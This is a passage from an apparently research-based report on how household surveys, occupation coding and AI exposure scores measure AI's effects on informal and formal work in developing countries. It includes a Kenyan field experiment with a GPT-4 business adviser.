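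The effects that researchers have measured so far are much smaller. De Souza estimated a fall of 2.6 per cent for administrative occupations in Brazil for each standard deviation of exposure to AI. A survey with separate quarterly samples would need about 2.3 million workers each quarter to detect a fall of that size in one such occupation. Duque made better use of the interviews by grouping everyone in the survey by predicted exposure instead of studying one occupation at a time.

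Small samples also make surveys overstate the effects they detect. In the example with separate samples, a fall is statistically significant only if the estimate is at least 12 per cent. If the true fall is 10 per cent, every survey that detects it will therefore overstate it. Comparing clerks with an equally small occupation that AI does not affect raises the MDC from 17.5 to about 25 per cent, because that group has sampling error too. A researcher who checks 50 occupations should also expect two or three significant changes by chance.

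Surveys detect changes in large groups much more reliably. IBGE found that the number of transport workers in Brazil, about 6 million, rose 4.9 per cent between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while employment in domestic service fell 5.0 per cent. Both changes were statistically significant. Brazil's register and its survey differed by 5.1 percentage points on annual growth in signed-card jobs in IT, finance and business services. If the survey measures that group about as precisely as transport workers, sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

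### Casual work and the seven-day question

Displacement is hard to measure because it moves people from jobs that household surveys record well into jobs that they record badly. This can distort a survey's trend, whereas missing the same share of work every quarter could leave the trend accurate even though the level was wrong. An experiment in urban Ghana shows how much the quality of recording can differ between jobs.

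*Measuring Employment* (Heath, Mansuri and colleagues, 2017) found that survey methods affected whether self-employed people reported working but made almost no difference for employees. In 2013, the researchers randomly divided 1,579 people into groups and interviewed some of them for ten weeks. One group answered questions about the past week in person, and another answered the same questions by telephone. A third group received three calls a week and reported on each of the previous two days. Among the self-employed, asking about two days instead of a week raised the share who reported any work in a given week by 15 percentage points. Interviewing by telephone instead of in person lowered it by 15 points.

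In the published version, Heath, Mansuri and colleagues (2020) attribute these effects to people who work from home or move around for work. The former billing clerk who sells lunches is one such worker. Suppose the question about the past week missed 15% of the 60,000 clerks who took up informal work in the invented country. The survey would then record 9,000 of them as having no work, overstating joblessness and understating the move into informal work.

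The higher figure may not be correct, since the researchers had no independent record of who had worked. People asked about shorter periods also reported fewer hours in the weeks when they worked, so total hours did not change significantly. Total hours may therefore be a steadier measure of self-employment than the number of people working, provided the interview method stays the same, because the self-employed reported 12 fewer hours a week when interviewed by phone.

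Given the telephone result, some of the collapse in informal employment in Mexico in spring 2020 may have come from the switch to telephone interviews, despite the statistics office's later checks.

Surveys may also count a casual labourer who finds work one week in three as employed at one interview and jobless at the next, although his livelihood hasn't changed. The World Bank warns that the usual question about work in the past seven days may miss such work, especially paid work in rural areas, and is developing methods that cover longer periods.

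### What interviewers ask, and who answers

Many people do not think of what they do as a job, so a survey's wording can affect whether it counts them as employed. *What did they say?* (Abraham, Anjum and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that randomly gave households in rural parts of two Indian states different versions of a questionnaire. Compared with a single question about each person's main activity in the past week, asking separately about several kinds of work raised women's measured employment by 10 percentage points but made no clear difference for men. Most of the additional women were doing unpaid work for a family business or farm. Asking the single question about each day of the week raised measured employment by about 7 points for women and 4 for men.

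*Closing the Gaps* (Contreras, Dinarte-Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested a survey change on 2,480 people in El Salvador. Before the standard questions, some households went through a list of common local activities, such as preparing food for sale. This raised measured employment by 4.0 percentage points overall and by 6.8 points among women, even though the standard questions already followed current international guidelines.

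Short questions can also produce errors in the other direction. *Do Labor Statistics Depend on How and to Whom the Questions Are Asked?* (Bardasi, Beegle and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment in Tanzania in which participation rates differed by as much as 10 percentage points between four versions of a survey. As Abraham and colleagues point out, more people initially said they worked when asked the short version, because some counted housework as work. Once the researchers removed housework, the short version's rate for women was about 5 points lower than the detailed version's.

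Interviewers often find only one person at home, who then answers for the whole household. In half of the labour force surveys in a review cited by Contreras and colleagues, these stand-ins gave 30 to 50 per cent of the answers. In the Indian experiment, husbands' answers put their wives' employment 6 points lower than the wives' own answers did. In Tanzania, stand-ins' answers lowered men's measured participation instead, so a correction that works in one country could make another country's figures worse.

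El Salvador's results on young men are the most relevant to AI. Requiring everyone to answer for themselves had no significant effect on average employment, but it narrowed the measured employment gap between younger and older men by 13.9 points. In Brazil, Duque found lower relative employment among young people. If young people increasingly earn money online in ways their parents do not recognise as work, a survey that relies on parents' answers could show youth employment falling when only the type of work has changed.

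The effect can be even larger, in relative terms, for small businesses. Malawi's statistical office ran two national surveys at the same time in 2016 and 2017, with the same questionnaire and field teams. One sought private interviews with each adult, while the other followed the usual practice of accepting answers from stand-ins. *Are You Being Asked?* (Kilic, Van den Broeck and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the usual practice lowered the share of women who reported running a non-farm business by 3.6 percentage points, or about 45 per cent. Stand-ins may not account for all of this drop, because the surveys differed in other ways and did not assign households at random.

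### Finding small businesses and measuring their earnings

A second World Bank experiment in urban Ghana compared two ways of counting informal businesses. In late 2022, one team interviewed 1,005 households in each of two cities, Kumasi and Tamale, about any business they ran. Another divided the same cities into squares of 150 by 150 metres and listed the businesses it found in a sample of them, adding neighbouring squares wherever businesses were numerous. Amankwah, Maemir and colleagues, in *Using Household Surveys and Specialized Enterprise Surveys to Measure Informal Enterprises*, report these estimates:

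| City | Household survey | Survey of city squares |
|---|---|---|
| Kumasi | 119,722 (106,530 to 132,914) | 67,548 (58,651 to 76,445) |
| Tamale | 88,820 (74,621 to 103,019) | 21,295 (17,242 to 25,348) |

The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals. They are far from overlapping because they measure only sampling error, and the gap comes mainly from the difference in methods. The survey of squares found fewer mobile businesses and could not list businesses that were closed when the team visited, such as night-time food stalls. The household survey may have counted some businesses twice if two households shared ownership, but this would explain the difference in Kumasi only if businesses there had an average of 1.7 owner households.

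Household surveys therefore seem better at finding someone who sells lunches from home or from a cart, but measuring what she earns is harder. In Kumasi, sales per business were about 40 per cent lower in the survey of squares than in the household survey, even after the researchers allowed for differences between the businesses. The way a survey finds businesses can affect the average income it records as well as the number of businesses it counts.

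Suppose the clerk used to earn 2,000 pesos a month. She now takes in 1,800 from selling lunches and spends 800 on ingredients and gas, so she earns 1,000, half her old pay. If she reports her takings as her income, the survey will record a loss of only 10 per cent. She could read her old wage off a payslip, but to report her new income accurately she has to subtract her costs, which she may never have done.

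Researchers in rich countries can check survey answers about earnings against tax records. Kilic and colleagues review American studies which found that people answering on behalf of single women understated the women's earnings, and that people with high incomes understated their own. Informal workers have few records to check against, and research on these errors in poorer countries is scarce. According to WIEGO's *Surveys on Informal Enterprises* (2026), the World Bank is testing better ways to measure small businesses' growth and performance in Nepal, and planned an experiment on sampling and question design in Kenya for late 2026.

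### Occupation codes

After an interview, coders assign an occupation code to an answer such as "I do the invoices". Their mistakes matter most when researchers follow individuals over time. Suppose billing clerks make up 2 per cent of workers, and coders put 10 per cent of them in other occupations and 0.2 per cent of all other workers among the clerks. These errors almost cancel out, so the recorded share of clerks stays at about 2 per cent. But if coders make new mistakes each quarter, about 19 per cent of the people recorded as clerks in one quarter will be recorded in another occupation in the next, even if nobody has moved.

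Broad categories avoid many of these mistakes but hide effects. Suppose clerks make up a quarter of an office-work category that employs 8 per cent of workers. If clerks' jobs fall by 17.5 per cent and nothing else changes, the category shrinks by 4.4 per cent. The invented survey, with separate quarterly samples, could reliably detect a fall in a group that size only if it were at least 8.5 per cent. Combining clerks with other office workers provides more interviews and so a smaller margin of error, but it reduces the percentage fall by more.

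According to the World Bank's *The Future of Surveys*, researchers already use language models to classify occupations, often at lower cost and with high accuracy. A statistical office that changes its coding method should still recode some old answers with the new one, because otherwise an improvement in coding could look like a sudden change in the work people do.

### Fewer people answering

*Eroding Participation in Labor Force Surveys*, an IMF working paper by Fotopoulou, Kejji and colleagues (2026), compiles response rates for 39 countries. Between 2013 and 2019, rates fell by about 1.5 percentage points a year where participation was voluntary, but did not change significantly where it was compulsory. By 2019, they averaged 67 per cent in voluntary surveys and 84 per cent in compulsory ones. Most of the 39 countries are rich, because few others publish response rates. Fotopoulou and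 colleagues assume the situation elsewhere is unlikely to be better. That is plausible for survey budgets, but some of the causes they list, such as the decline of landlines, matter less where interviewers mostly visit homes.

Losing interviews does not by itself make a survey much less precise. If the response rate in the invented survey fell from 80 to 60 per cent, the number of workers in the sample would drop from 50,000 to 37,500 and the MDC for separate samples would rise from 17.5 to about 20 per cent.

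Non-response is a bigger problem if the people who stop answering differ from those who continue. If 60 per cent of people in every occupation used to respond and the rate fell to 58 per cent among clerks alone, the number of clerks would appear to fall by 3.3 per cent even if none had lost their jobs, which is more than the effect de Souza found. Statistical offices give more weight to groups that respond less, such as city dwellers, but they can seldom do this for occupations because they do not know the occupations of the people who refuse. Fotopoulou and colleagues cite evidence that non-response is high among young adults in Sweden and that, in the United States, gaps in the data are larger for occupation, industry and earnings.

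### When the definition of employment changes

The 2013 definition of employment leaves out people who farm mainly to feed their own household. Most statistical offices were still adopting it when *Who Is Employed?* (Gaddis, Oseni and colleagues, 2023) examined its effects in sub-Saharan Africa. Each country's employment series breaks in the year it makes the change.

Rwanda introduced the new definition in its first labour force survey in 2016. Labour force participation fell from almost 90 per cent for both sexes to 42 per cent for women and 61 per cent for men, according to Data2X's *ICLS 19 Rwanda Case Study* (2021). International databases can include such a break without making it obvious. A World Bank blog post describes a series in which Rwandan women's participation drops from 84 per cent in 2014 to 52 per cent in 2019, and attributes the drop to the change in definition.

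The new definition also changes the employment shares of occupations unrelated to farming. Suppose the invented country has 200,000 clerks among its 10 million workers, and 3 million of those workers farm for their own use. Excluding the farmers raises clerks' share of employment from 2 to 2.9 per cent, although the number of clerks is unchanged. Using surveys from Nigeria and Malawi, the World Bank explains that people who spend most of their time on their own crops but also make bricks or run a small shop are still counted as employed, but now as industrial or service workers.

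Researchers can avoid part of this problem by comparing the number of clerks instead of their share of employment. They can also recalculate earlier years under the new definition if the older questionnaires asked what households did with their crops. If not, they have to start a new series, and one that starts after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 has no earlier data for comparison.

Changes in definition can also cause breaks in data on informal employment. South Africa adopted a new definition in the third quarter of 2025, which reclassified around 400,000 workers from formal to informal employment, according to TIPS's *The Real Economy Bulletin* (2025). A researcher looking for AI displacement could easily mistake this for workers losing formal jobs. The change should not affect total employment, since an official at the national statistics office said the revised survey measures employment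 and unemployment as before (EWN's *Revision to Stats SA employment questionnaire reveals data changes* (2025)).

### How often and how late countries publish

All these calculations assume that a country has a survey every quarter. Fotopoulou and colleagues checked official releases in a commercial database and found monthly or quarterly labour data for 38 of 40 advanced economies and 55 of 85 emerging markets, but only 10 of 70 low-income countries. They found no data at all for 62 per cent of the low-income countries, though some of these countries may have published figures that the database did not include.

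Poorer countries also tend to publish survey results later. Brazil's statistics agency, IBGE, published results for April to June 2026 on 30 July. In Europe, 93 per cent of countries publish within 90 days, compared with 11 per cent in the IMF's sub-Saharan Africa region. Many low-income countries take more than two years or had published nothing for the period from 2022 to 2024. With a two-year delay, results for 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, would not have appeared until the end of 2025.

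IMF staff also assess whether each member country's data are good enough to follow its economy. The standard form did not cover labour statistics, but staff raised them as a gap in 33 per cent of 161 assessments. Among low-income countries in sub-Saharan Africa, the share was about 71 per cent. Staff listed poor coverage of informal work as one of the problems.

### Following the same people

Surveys that re-interview the same people can show what former clerks do next, but small recording errors distort measured job changes much more than they distort employment totals. In South Africa's quarterly survey, about 8.6 per cent of people without work appear to find a job by the next quarter, and 8.2 per cent of those in work appear to lose theirs. *Estimating employment transitions while accounting for classification error* (Prinsloo, Burger and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the true rates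 are both about 2.9 per cent, and that the survey records job status wrongly for 3 per cent of people.

If the survey records a person's status wrongly 3 per cent of the time, someone whose status has not changed will appear to have changed 5.8 per cent of the time (2 × 0.03 × 0.97), because the survey is wrong in one quarter and right in the other. Adding the true changes gives a little under 9 per cent. The errors were visible because many of the moves seemed to reverse. Based on the quarterly rates, 15.8 per cent of jobless people should have been in work two quarters later, but the figure was 11.1 per cent.

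Some of those reversals could be real, for example if new jobs often end quickly. An estimate that allows for this found that errors inflated measured movement between work and joblessness by only 25 per cent, rather than nearly tripling it. Either way, anyone counting clerks who leave work should use at least three interviews per person. They should also check that the records belong to the same person, because the error rate was about 14 per cent among people whose reported age or schooling changed in impossible ways.

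Sample size is a harder limit. Of the 1,000 clerks in the hypothetical survey, a design like Brazil's would reach about 200 again a year later. If AI had displaced 5 per cent of them, researchers would have to estimate how many had moved into informal work from just ten people. They could combine several years of data, but each household stays in the sample for only five quarters, and most of the move into informal work after Brazil's tariff cuts came more than five years later. Interviewers also return to the same dwelling, so they lose a clerk who moves back to her parents' home. Following people for years and to new addresses would fix both problems, but travel and tracing make it expensive.

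### Monthly rounds and telephone calls

India began publishing monthly results from its main household survey of work in 2025. Monthly rounds can show a turning point in total employment sooner, and they catch short spells without work if interviewers return to the same homes. If a displaced clerk looks for work for eight weeks before she starts selling food, a survey that visits her every 13 weeks has about a 62 per cent chance of finding her unemployed, while one that visits every month would always find her unemployed.

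Monthly figures are less useful for small occupations. If an office spreads the same number of interviews over three months and publishes each month separately, the MDC for two separate samples rises from 17.5 to about 30 per cent. Keeping it at 17.5 per cent would take three times as many interviews. Brazil avoids the need for extra interviews by publishing an average of the latest three months every month, so each new figure shares two months of data with the last. The average is more precise than a single month's figure but slower to show changes.

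Whether telephone interviews make frequent data collection cheaper depends on how long a survey lasts. In the Ghanaian experiment, Heath and colleagues spent $82.61 per person on weekly visits and $89.48 on weekly calls, partly because they gave the people they called a phone and credit. They calculate that calls would have been cheaper if the survey had lasted 16 weeks instead of ten. People also missed 11.2 per cent of weekly calls, compared with 6.4 per cent of visits.

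The larger problem is that telephone results are hard to compare with in-person results. In Nigeria, some measures of living standards and livelihoods differed by up to 63 per cent between the two kinds of interview, according to the World Bank. Telephone surveys are therefore best used to call the same people repeatedly and compare their answers with those from earlier calls, not earlier visits. The World Bank and Nigeria's statistics bureau are testing a statistical model that combines data from frequent calls with a national survey to improve estimates of farm and casual work.

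Improving a survey's questions costs less than enlarging its sample. Contreras and colleagues estimate that narrowing a measured gap between men and women, or young and old, by one percentage point added 1.5 to 2.4 per cent to the cost of their survey. The activity list narrowed the gap between men and women in paid and unpaid work by 8.2 points, so at that rate it would add roughly 12 to 20 per cent. It would also create a new break in the series, and to measure its size a statistical office would need to ask separate random groups the old and new questions for at least a few quarters.

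### Starting from the register

Statistical offices in Norway and Poland use registers to correct survey results for people who do not respond. The Netherlands interviews extra people from its register of jobseekers to make its unemployment figures more precise, as Fotopoulou and colleagues describe. Brazil could use the same approach to study displacement. Because a general sample may include too few former clerks, it could sample people whose registered clerical jobs have ended and ask them what they do now.

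If 2,000 dismissed clerks answered and 60 per cent were working informally, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points. At Ghana's cost of $82.61 per person for ten weekly visits, the survey would cost around $165,000. The real cost could be quite different, since the sample would be spread over a whole country but would need fewer interviews. The survey would also need a similar group of clerks who kept their jobs, to show how earnings would have changed without dismissal, and including them would roughly double the cost.

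Such a survey needs a register with reliable contact details and a law that lets statisticians use them, which many low-income countries lack. It would show what happened to people who lost registered jobs, but statisticians could attribute the losses to AI only with further evidence, such as answers about AI use at respondents' old workplaces. It would miss freelancers who never had a registered job and young people whom nobody hired. To find them, a statistical office would need a general household survey, ideally with extra interviews in cities where many school leavers used to start in office work.

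## Task change inside informal jobs

In 2023, researchers gave several hundred Kenyan business owners an AI adviser on their phones. Over the next two months, the weaker businesses did about 8 per cent worse than similar ones without it, while the stronger ones may have done about 15 per cent better. A count of jobs could not have detected these effects, because nobody had to lose or change a job. Such experiments are rare, and much of the published evidence on AI and informal workers' tasks comes instead from exposure scores. These scores usually assume that everyone with the same occupation code does the same tasks, which is a poor fit for informal work.

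### How to build an exposure score

Researchers typically start from a list of the tasks in each occupation. They rate how well AI could do each task, average the ratings, and assign the average to everyone in a labour force survey with that occupation's code.

The task lists rarely come from the country being studied. *Interpreting AI Exposure Estimates* (Hurulle and Ekanayake, 2026), a policy note from the Sri Lankan think tank LIRNEasia, compares the main ones. The American O*NET database has about 19,000 tasks for some 900 occupations, and a Polish classification has nearly 30,000 tasks for about 2,500. The international classification, ISCO-08, matches the codes that most statistical offices use, but it has only 3,123 tasks for 436 occupations. It groups orthopaedic surgeons with other specialist doctors, for example.

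In early studies, computer science students or paid online workers rated what AI could do. Newer studies mostly use language models to produce the ratings, and experts often check the results. The ratings go out of date quickly. Hurulle and Ekanayake cite an estimate that language models could do about 50 per cent of a customer service representative's tasks in late 2022 and about 80 per cent two years later. Two models given identical instructions can also give different results for which occupations have become more exposed.

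Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta (2024), in *Buffer or Bottleneck?*, a joint ILO and World Bank study of Latin America, used ratings by GPT-4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each occupation has a mean rating, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which is larger when its tasks differ more from one another. The study sorts occupations as follows:

- **Automation potential:** μ is above 0.6 and μ − σ is above 0.5, so AI could do most of the tasks.
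- **Augmentation potential:** μ is below 0.4 and μ + σ is above 0.6, so AI could do some tasks, but a person is still needed for most of them.
- **"The big unknown":** the occupation falls between these two groups and could move towards either.

The remaining occupations count as unaffected.

### Two people with one occupation code

Suppose an interviewer meets a registered bookkeeper and a shopkeeper's niece who helps in the family shop. Both say they keep the accounts, so a coder gives both the occupation code for accounts clerks, even though their working days have little in common. The ratings here are invented.

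| Registered bookkeeper | Rating | Shopkeeper's niece | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters invoices in accounting software | 0.8 | Writes the day's sales in a notebook | 0.4 |
| Matches bank statements to the books | 0.7 | Counts the cash | 0.1 |
| Prepares tax returns | 0.7 | Asks neighbours to pay what they owe | 0.3 |
| Writes monthly summaries | 0.8 | Works out what to reorder | 0.6 |
| Answers suppliers' questions about payments | 0.5 | Unpacks deliveries and serves customers | 0.1 |
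| **Mean** | **0.70** | **Mean** | **0.30** |

The bookkeeper's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.11, so μ − σ is 0.59 and her job has automation potential. The niece's have a standard deviation of 0.19, so μ + σ is 0.49 and her job counts as unaffected. But the official task list describes the bookkeeper's work, and the survey assigns the score from that list to both women. If a country had 50,000 workers like each of them, it would appear to have 100,000 accounts clerks whose jobs AI could automate, twice the true number.

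The niece's score also depends on how she describes herself. If she had told the interviewer that she helps in the shop, she would have received a shop assistant's score for the same work. This problem is especially likely to affect people who do a bit of everything, as many do in small family businesses.

Mishra raises a similar concern about India, where the same occupation code may cover different tasks than it does in the United States. India's survey data also sort workers into only 130 occupation groups, so each score averages many kinds of job.

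### Estimates for Latin America and for 135 countries

In the 2024 study, between 26 and 38 per cent of jobs in most Latin American and Caribbean countries had some exposure to generative AI. Only 2 to 5 per cent had automation potential, another 8 to 14 per cent had augmentation potential, and the largest group was the "big unknown". Automation potential was highest among young, urban, educated women with formal jobs in finance or the public sector. In Colombia, 5.5 per cent of women's jobs and 1.6 per cent of men's had automation potential.

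Some of the national figures rely partly on data from another country. Half of the 16 household surveys behind the detailed results recorded only broad occupation groups. For Argentina, Bolivia, Guatemala and Nicaragua, Gmyrek and colleagues filled in the detail using the mix of occupations in a similar country. If an occupation was unusually common in Guatemala, the country's estimate could miss that.

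The ILO has since replaced the index, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) applies the new index to 135 countries, excluding China, that together have two thirds of the world's workers. This index combines the Polish task list with a survey of 1,640 workers, expert checks and AI ratings. It replaces the three old categories with four "gradients" of exposure. In the first two, AI is more likely to assist workers, and in the last two it is more likely to replace them.

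When it launched its annual development report in August 2026, the World Bank estimated that generative AI puts 4.5 per cent of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation (World Bank, 2026).

| Estimate | Countries | Jobs at risk of automation | Jobs AI could assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmyrek and colleagues, 2024 | Latin America and the Caribbean | 2–5% | 8–14% |
| Gmyrek and colleagues, 2026 | 135 countries | about 8% | about 17% |
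| World Bank, 2026 | Low- and middle-income | 4.5% | 16.2% |
| World Bank, 2026 | High-income | 14.2% | 18.7% |

The risk of automation differs much more between rich and poor countries than the potential for assistance does, mainly because rich countries have more clerks and other office workers. Graduates' exposure is fairly similar everywhere, at 32.5 per cent in low-income countries and 37.7 per cent in high-income ones, according to the 2026 ILO paper.

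The 4.5 per cent figure is an average over all jobs and is not a forecast of job losses. In the invented country of 10 million workers, it would mean 450,000 jobs at risk. If these were spread evenly, 4.5 per cent of registered jobs would be at risk. If they were all registered office jobs, about 11 per cent of registered jobs would be at risk, and no informal ones. The average is the same in both cases, but a government would need very different policies.

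### Access to computers, phones and the internet

Both ILO papers adjust their estimates for workers' access to technology. The 2024 study predicted who used a computer at work. Among the jobs that AI could assist, it estimated that 44 per cent of those held by women and 50 per cent of those held by men were done without a computer, or about 17 million jobs in 16 countries. The 2026 paper used internet access instead and covered 49 countries, where people without internet access held 66.9 million (15 per cent) of the 441.8 million jobs that AI could assist.

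The fall from about half to 15 per cent does not show that the problem is shrinking, because the two figures cover different countries and many more people have internet access at home than a computer at work. The gap remains very large in the poorest countries. In Mali, 12 per cent of jobs have some exposure, but only a tenth of the people who hold them are online, so just 1.2 per cent of all workers are both exposed and online. Nearly all shop assistants in Poland have internet access, compared with 4.3 per cent in Guinea-Bissau.

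Workers at risk of automation are more likely to have internet access. In low-income countries, 13.2 per cent of graduates have jobs at risk of automation, and 72 per cent of those graduates have internet access. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that poor countries may experience AI's disruption sooner than its benefits.

This is plausible, but the access data are better for measuring benefits than disruption. Household surveys mostly record whether someone's home is connected, and the paper predicts home connections for 18 countries without such data. An employer who replaces a clerk with software needs a connection at the office, not at the clerk's home.

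For informal workers, an adjustment for access to AI depends heavily on which device it counts. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (Ravindran, Srividhya and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, reports that about 4 per cent of rural Indian households owned a computer in 2022–23, while about 82 per cent had a smartphone in 2025. An adjustment based on computers would therefore treat nearly all rural informal workers as unable to use AI, while one based on smartphones would include most of them. Neither would account for the cost of data or whether an AI system works well in a local language.

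### The same occupation in richer and poorer countries

To check whether an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere, Gmyrek and colleagues used two skills surveys covering 46 countries. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, runs one called PIAAC. The World Bank ran the other, STEP, in the cities of 15 low- and middle-income countries. PIAAC asks workers, for example, how often they read manuals or professional articles and how often they face problems that take at least 30 minutes to solve well. The answers to such questions form a measure of "non-routine analytical" tasks, which generative AI is most able to help with.

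Workers in poorer countries did substantially fewer of these tasks, even in highly exposed occupations. When the researchers recalculated exposure from the work people did instead of their job titles, Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell well down the country ranking, while Japan and Singapore rose. The usual scores therefore probably overstate how much AI could change work in poorer countries.

The evidence for this is less direct than it seems. In the STEP countries, an average of 38 per cent of people did not answer the questions about reading. The researchers instead used a question that nearly everyone answered, about computer use. They estimated how computer use related to each type of task in PIAAC, and applied the same formula in the STEP countries:

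Predicted task score = α + β × (computer use at work)

Here α and β are the numbers that best fit the PIAAC data. The formula gives anyone who rarely uses a computer a low analytical score. The shopkeeper's niece would score low even if she spent an hour every evening working out in a notebook what sells and which neighbours to trust with credit. Earlier research found that the predicted scores correlate strongly with the answers people did give. Even so, the finding that workers in these countries do fewer analytical tasks partly repeats the finding that they use computers less.

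The STEP surveys also date from 2012 to 2016 and leave out rural areas. More importantly for informal work, the comparison is between countries, so it does not show how the niece's tasks differ from those of a bookkeeper in the same city. A skills survey that also recorded whether each job was formal could show this.

### Whether informal workers are less exposed

The 2024 study of Latin America, like most others, found that informal workers were less exposed to AI than formal ones. But Dalben (2025), using Brazil's household survey, PNAD Contínua, found that informal occupations were often more exposed, and attributes this to the tasks they involve. Dalben's paper, *The Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on the Brazilian Labor Market*, is a student research project at the Fundação Getulio Vargas.

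The two studies used different scores. Dalben used the AI Occupational Exposure index (AIOE), which was designed for the United States. It links abilities that AI has, such as recognising images or producing language, to the human abilities each occupation requires. An occupation that depends on talking to people can therefore score highly even if AI could not take over its main tasks. Gmyrek and colleagues considered using the index for Latin America but rejected it because it rated an unrealistically wide group of managers and professionals as highly exposed.

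Another possible reason is that a result about occupations may not hold for workers. Suppose a city's informal workers are 50,000 tutors, 50,000 translators and 900,000 street traders, and only the tutors and translators are highly exposed. Two of the three occupations are then highly exposed but nine in ten workers are not, so both findings could be correct.

The definition of informality can also change the result. One of the two definitions in the Latin American study counts self-employed people as informal only if they have no degree. It therefore excludes a graduate who translates for cash without registering or paying contributions. Since exposure rises with education, this definition almost automatically makes informal workers look less exposed. A study that classified people by registration would count the translator as informal and find higher exposure among informal workers. The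 study's other definition, based on pension rights, covers only employees and leaves out the self-employed.

AI could clearly assist with some self-employed work. In the Latin American study, this included the work of market sellers, hairdressers and motorcycle drivers as well as architects, photographers and musicians. An average for all informal workers is of little use for understanding any of these groups.

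Dalben also finds lower median wages in occupations more exposed to AI, and suggests that AI may have begun to replace workers. The correlation is weak evidence of replacement, because pay in those occupations could have been lower before AI arrived.

According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, most exposure measures are highly correlated with one another. They can still lead to different conclusions. For example, de Souza's estimate of AI's effect on registered jobs in Brazil changed sign depending on the score used. For informal work, the bigger problem is that all these scores start from a description of the job by someone other than the worker. Direct evidence has to come from people who use AI or are affected when others use it.

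### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

The Kenyan study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024), is a randomised experiment, so it can measure AI's actual effects on businesses rather than its potential effects. The researchers recruited 640 small-business owners through Facebook advertisements, including owners of poultry farms, fast-food outlets and cybercafes. They randomly gave some owners access to a GPT-4-based adviser through WhatsApp and gave the rest a standard business guide.

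Owners could ask anything about their business, and the adviser usually replied with three to five suggestions suited to small Kenyan firms. If an owner asked how to raise money, for instance, it would suggest family, friends or an informal savings group instead of venture capital. The researchers surveyed everyone three times beforehand and four times in the two months afterwards, and combined weekly and monthly sales and profits into one index. About 97 per cent of the owners completed all four later surveys.

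| Group | Effect on the index, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval | Approximate change in sales or profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All owners | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | No clear change |
| Weaker half beforehand | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | −8% |
| Stronger half beforehand | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | +15% |

The harm to weaker businesses is better established than the benefit to stronger ones, because the confidence interval for the benefit includes zero. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant, and the researchers planned this test before they saw the results. In the later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the estimated loss for weaker businesses is nearly 10 per cent.

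Stronger and weaker owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. Weaker owners with the adviser were 11.8 percentage points more likely than those without it to mention cutting prices or advertising. Stronger owners more often found changes that suited their particular business. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the research team's article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes a cybercafe that began renting out gaming accessories and a car wash that sold cold drinks to waiting customers. This explanation is more tentative than the main result because it comes from an exploratory analysis of what owners wrote.

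Generic advice could hurt an informal business. Suppose the former billing clerk, who takes in 1,800 pesos a month and has costs of 800, follows a chatbot's suggestion to cut her prices by 10 per cent. If she sells the same number of lunches, her takings fall to 1,620 pesos and her profit falls by 18 per cent, from 1,000 to 820. She would need many more customers to make up the difference, and each additional lunch would also cost money to cook.

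Even a labour force survey that asked about earnings could have missed the Kenyan results, because the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. To find the effect, a survey would have to distinguish AI users from non-users, and businesses that were already doing well from those that were struggling.

The people in the experiment were not typical informal workers. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year. Participants were also willing to complete several rounds of surveys. Monthly profits ranged from about $15 near the bottom to $340 near the top, so some of the businesses were tiny, but the researchers recruited owners of small and medium-sized firms in general. The experiment also used GPT-4, which is now an old model. A newer one might give better advice, but it would not necessarily help owners choose which suggestions to follow.

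### Small firms and workers on platforms

For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), researchers interviewed people in small Kenyan and Nigerian businesses between July and October 2023 and invited them to demonstrate how they used AI. The participants included a product designer at an architectural firm and the heads of IT and telecommunications companies, who used chatbots and image generators. Participants had to have used generative AI for work at least three times a week for six months, so the study is a good source on how regular users work but cannot show how common they are.

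Surveys of firms can estimate AI use only among the firms they cover. The World Bank surveyed formal firms with more than five employees in countries including India, Kenya, Mexico and Nigeria. On average, about 20 per cent had recently used an AI chatbot in their business, compared with 34 per cent in the United States. In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, however, more than half of workers are self-employed, so a survey like this would leave them out.

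AI often changes the jobs of people who drive or deliver through apps without their choosing to use it. Ravindran and colleagues cite a study of India's gig economy by Kumar and Narayanan, in which algorithms influenced how platforms assigned work and judged performance. Many of the workers believed a person made these decisions. These workers would probably tell an interviewer that AI didn't affect their work.

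Online freelancers face more direct competition from AI. Gmyrek and colleagues cite a study by Betai and Chen of a large online marketplace where clients are mostly in rich countries and many freelancers are in developing ones. After ChatGPT's launch, the number of outsourced positions fell by an average of 39 per cent and the value of contracts by 48 per cent. A relatively small group of freelancers benefited by moving to more complex, higher-value work. These figures describe one marketplace, so they do not show how many freelancers found clients elsewhere or left this kind of work. Still, they give reason to doubt that low average exposure protects all informal workers.

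### Effects on people who never use AI

AI can also change the incomes of informal workers who never use it and whose tasks stay the same. Ravindran and colleagues argue that in India such indirect effects are likely to matter more for informal workers than AI doing their tasks. They name several ways this could happen:

- **Prices:** If AI makes large suppliers and shops more efficient, a small shopkeeper may pay less for stock but also face cheaper competitors.
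- **Local demand:** If call centres and IT firms cut staff, people nearby have less money to spend on food stalls, taxis and repairs.
- **Credit:** Lenders can use AI to judge borrowers from digital payments and online sales. A trader without a bank record might get her first loan this way, while one who deals only in cash might be turned down.
- **Platforms:** AI systems that assign rides, set prices and rate workers affect what drivers and couriers earn.
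- **Business survival:** A small shop may close because the formal businesses around it have closed, even if AI could do none of the shopkeeper's work.

The paper acknowledges that it does not measure any of these effects. It bases its framework almost entirely on evidence from formal jobs and calls for separate research on informal ones. The World Bank describes similar knock-on effects, including changes in energy prices and trade, which could reach countries where few people use AI.

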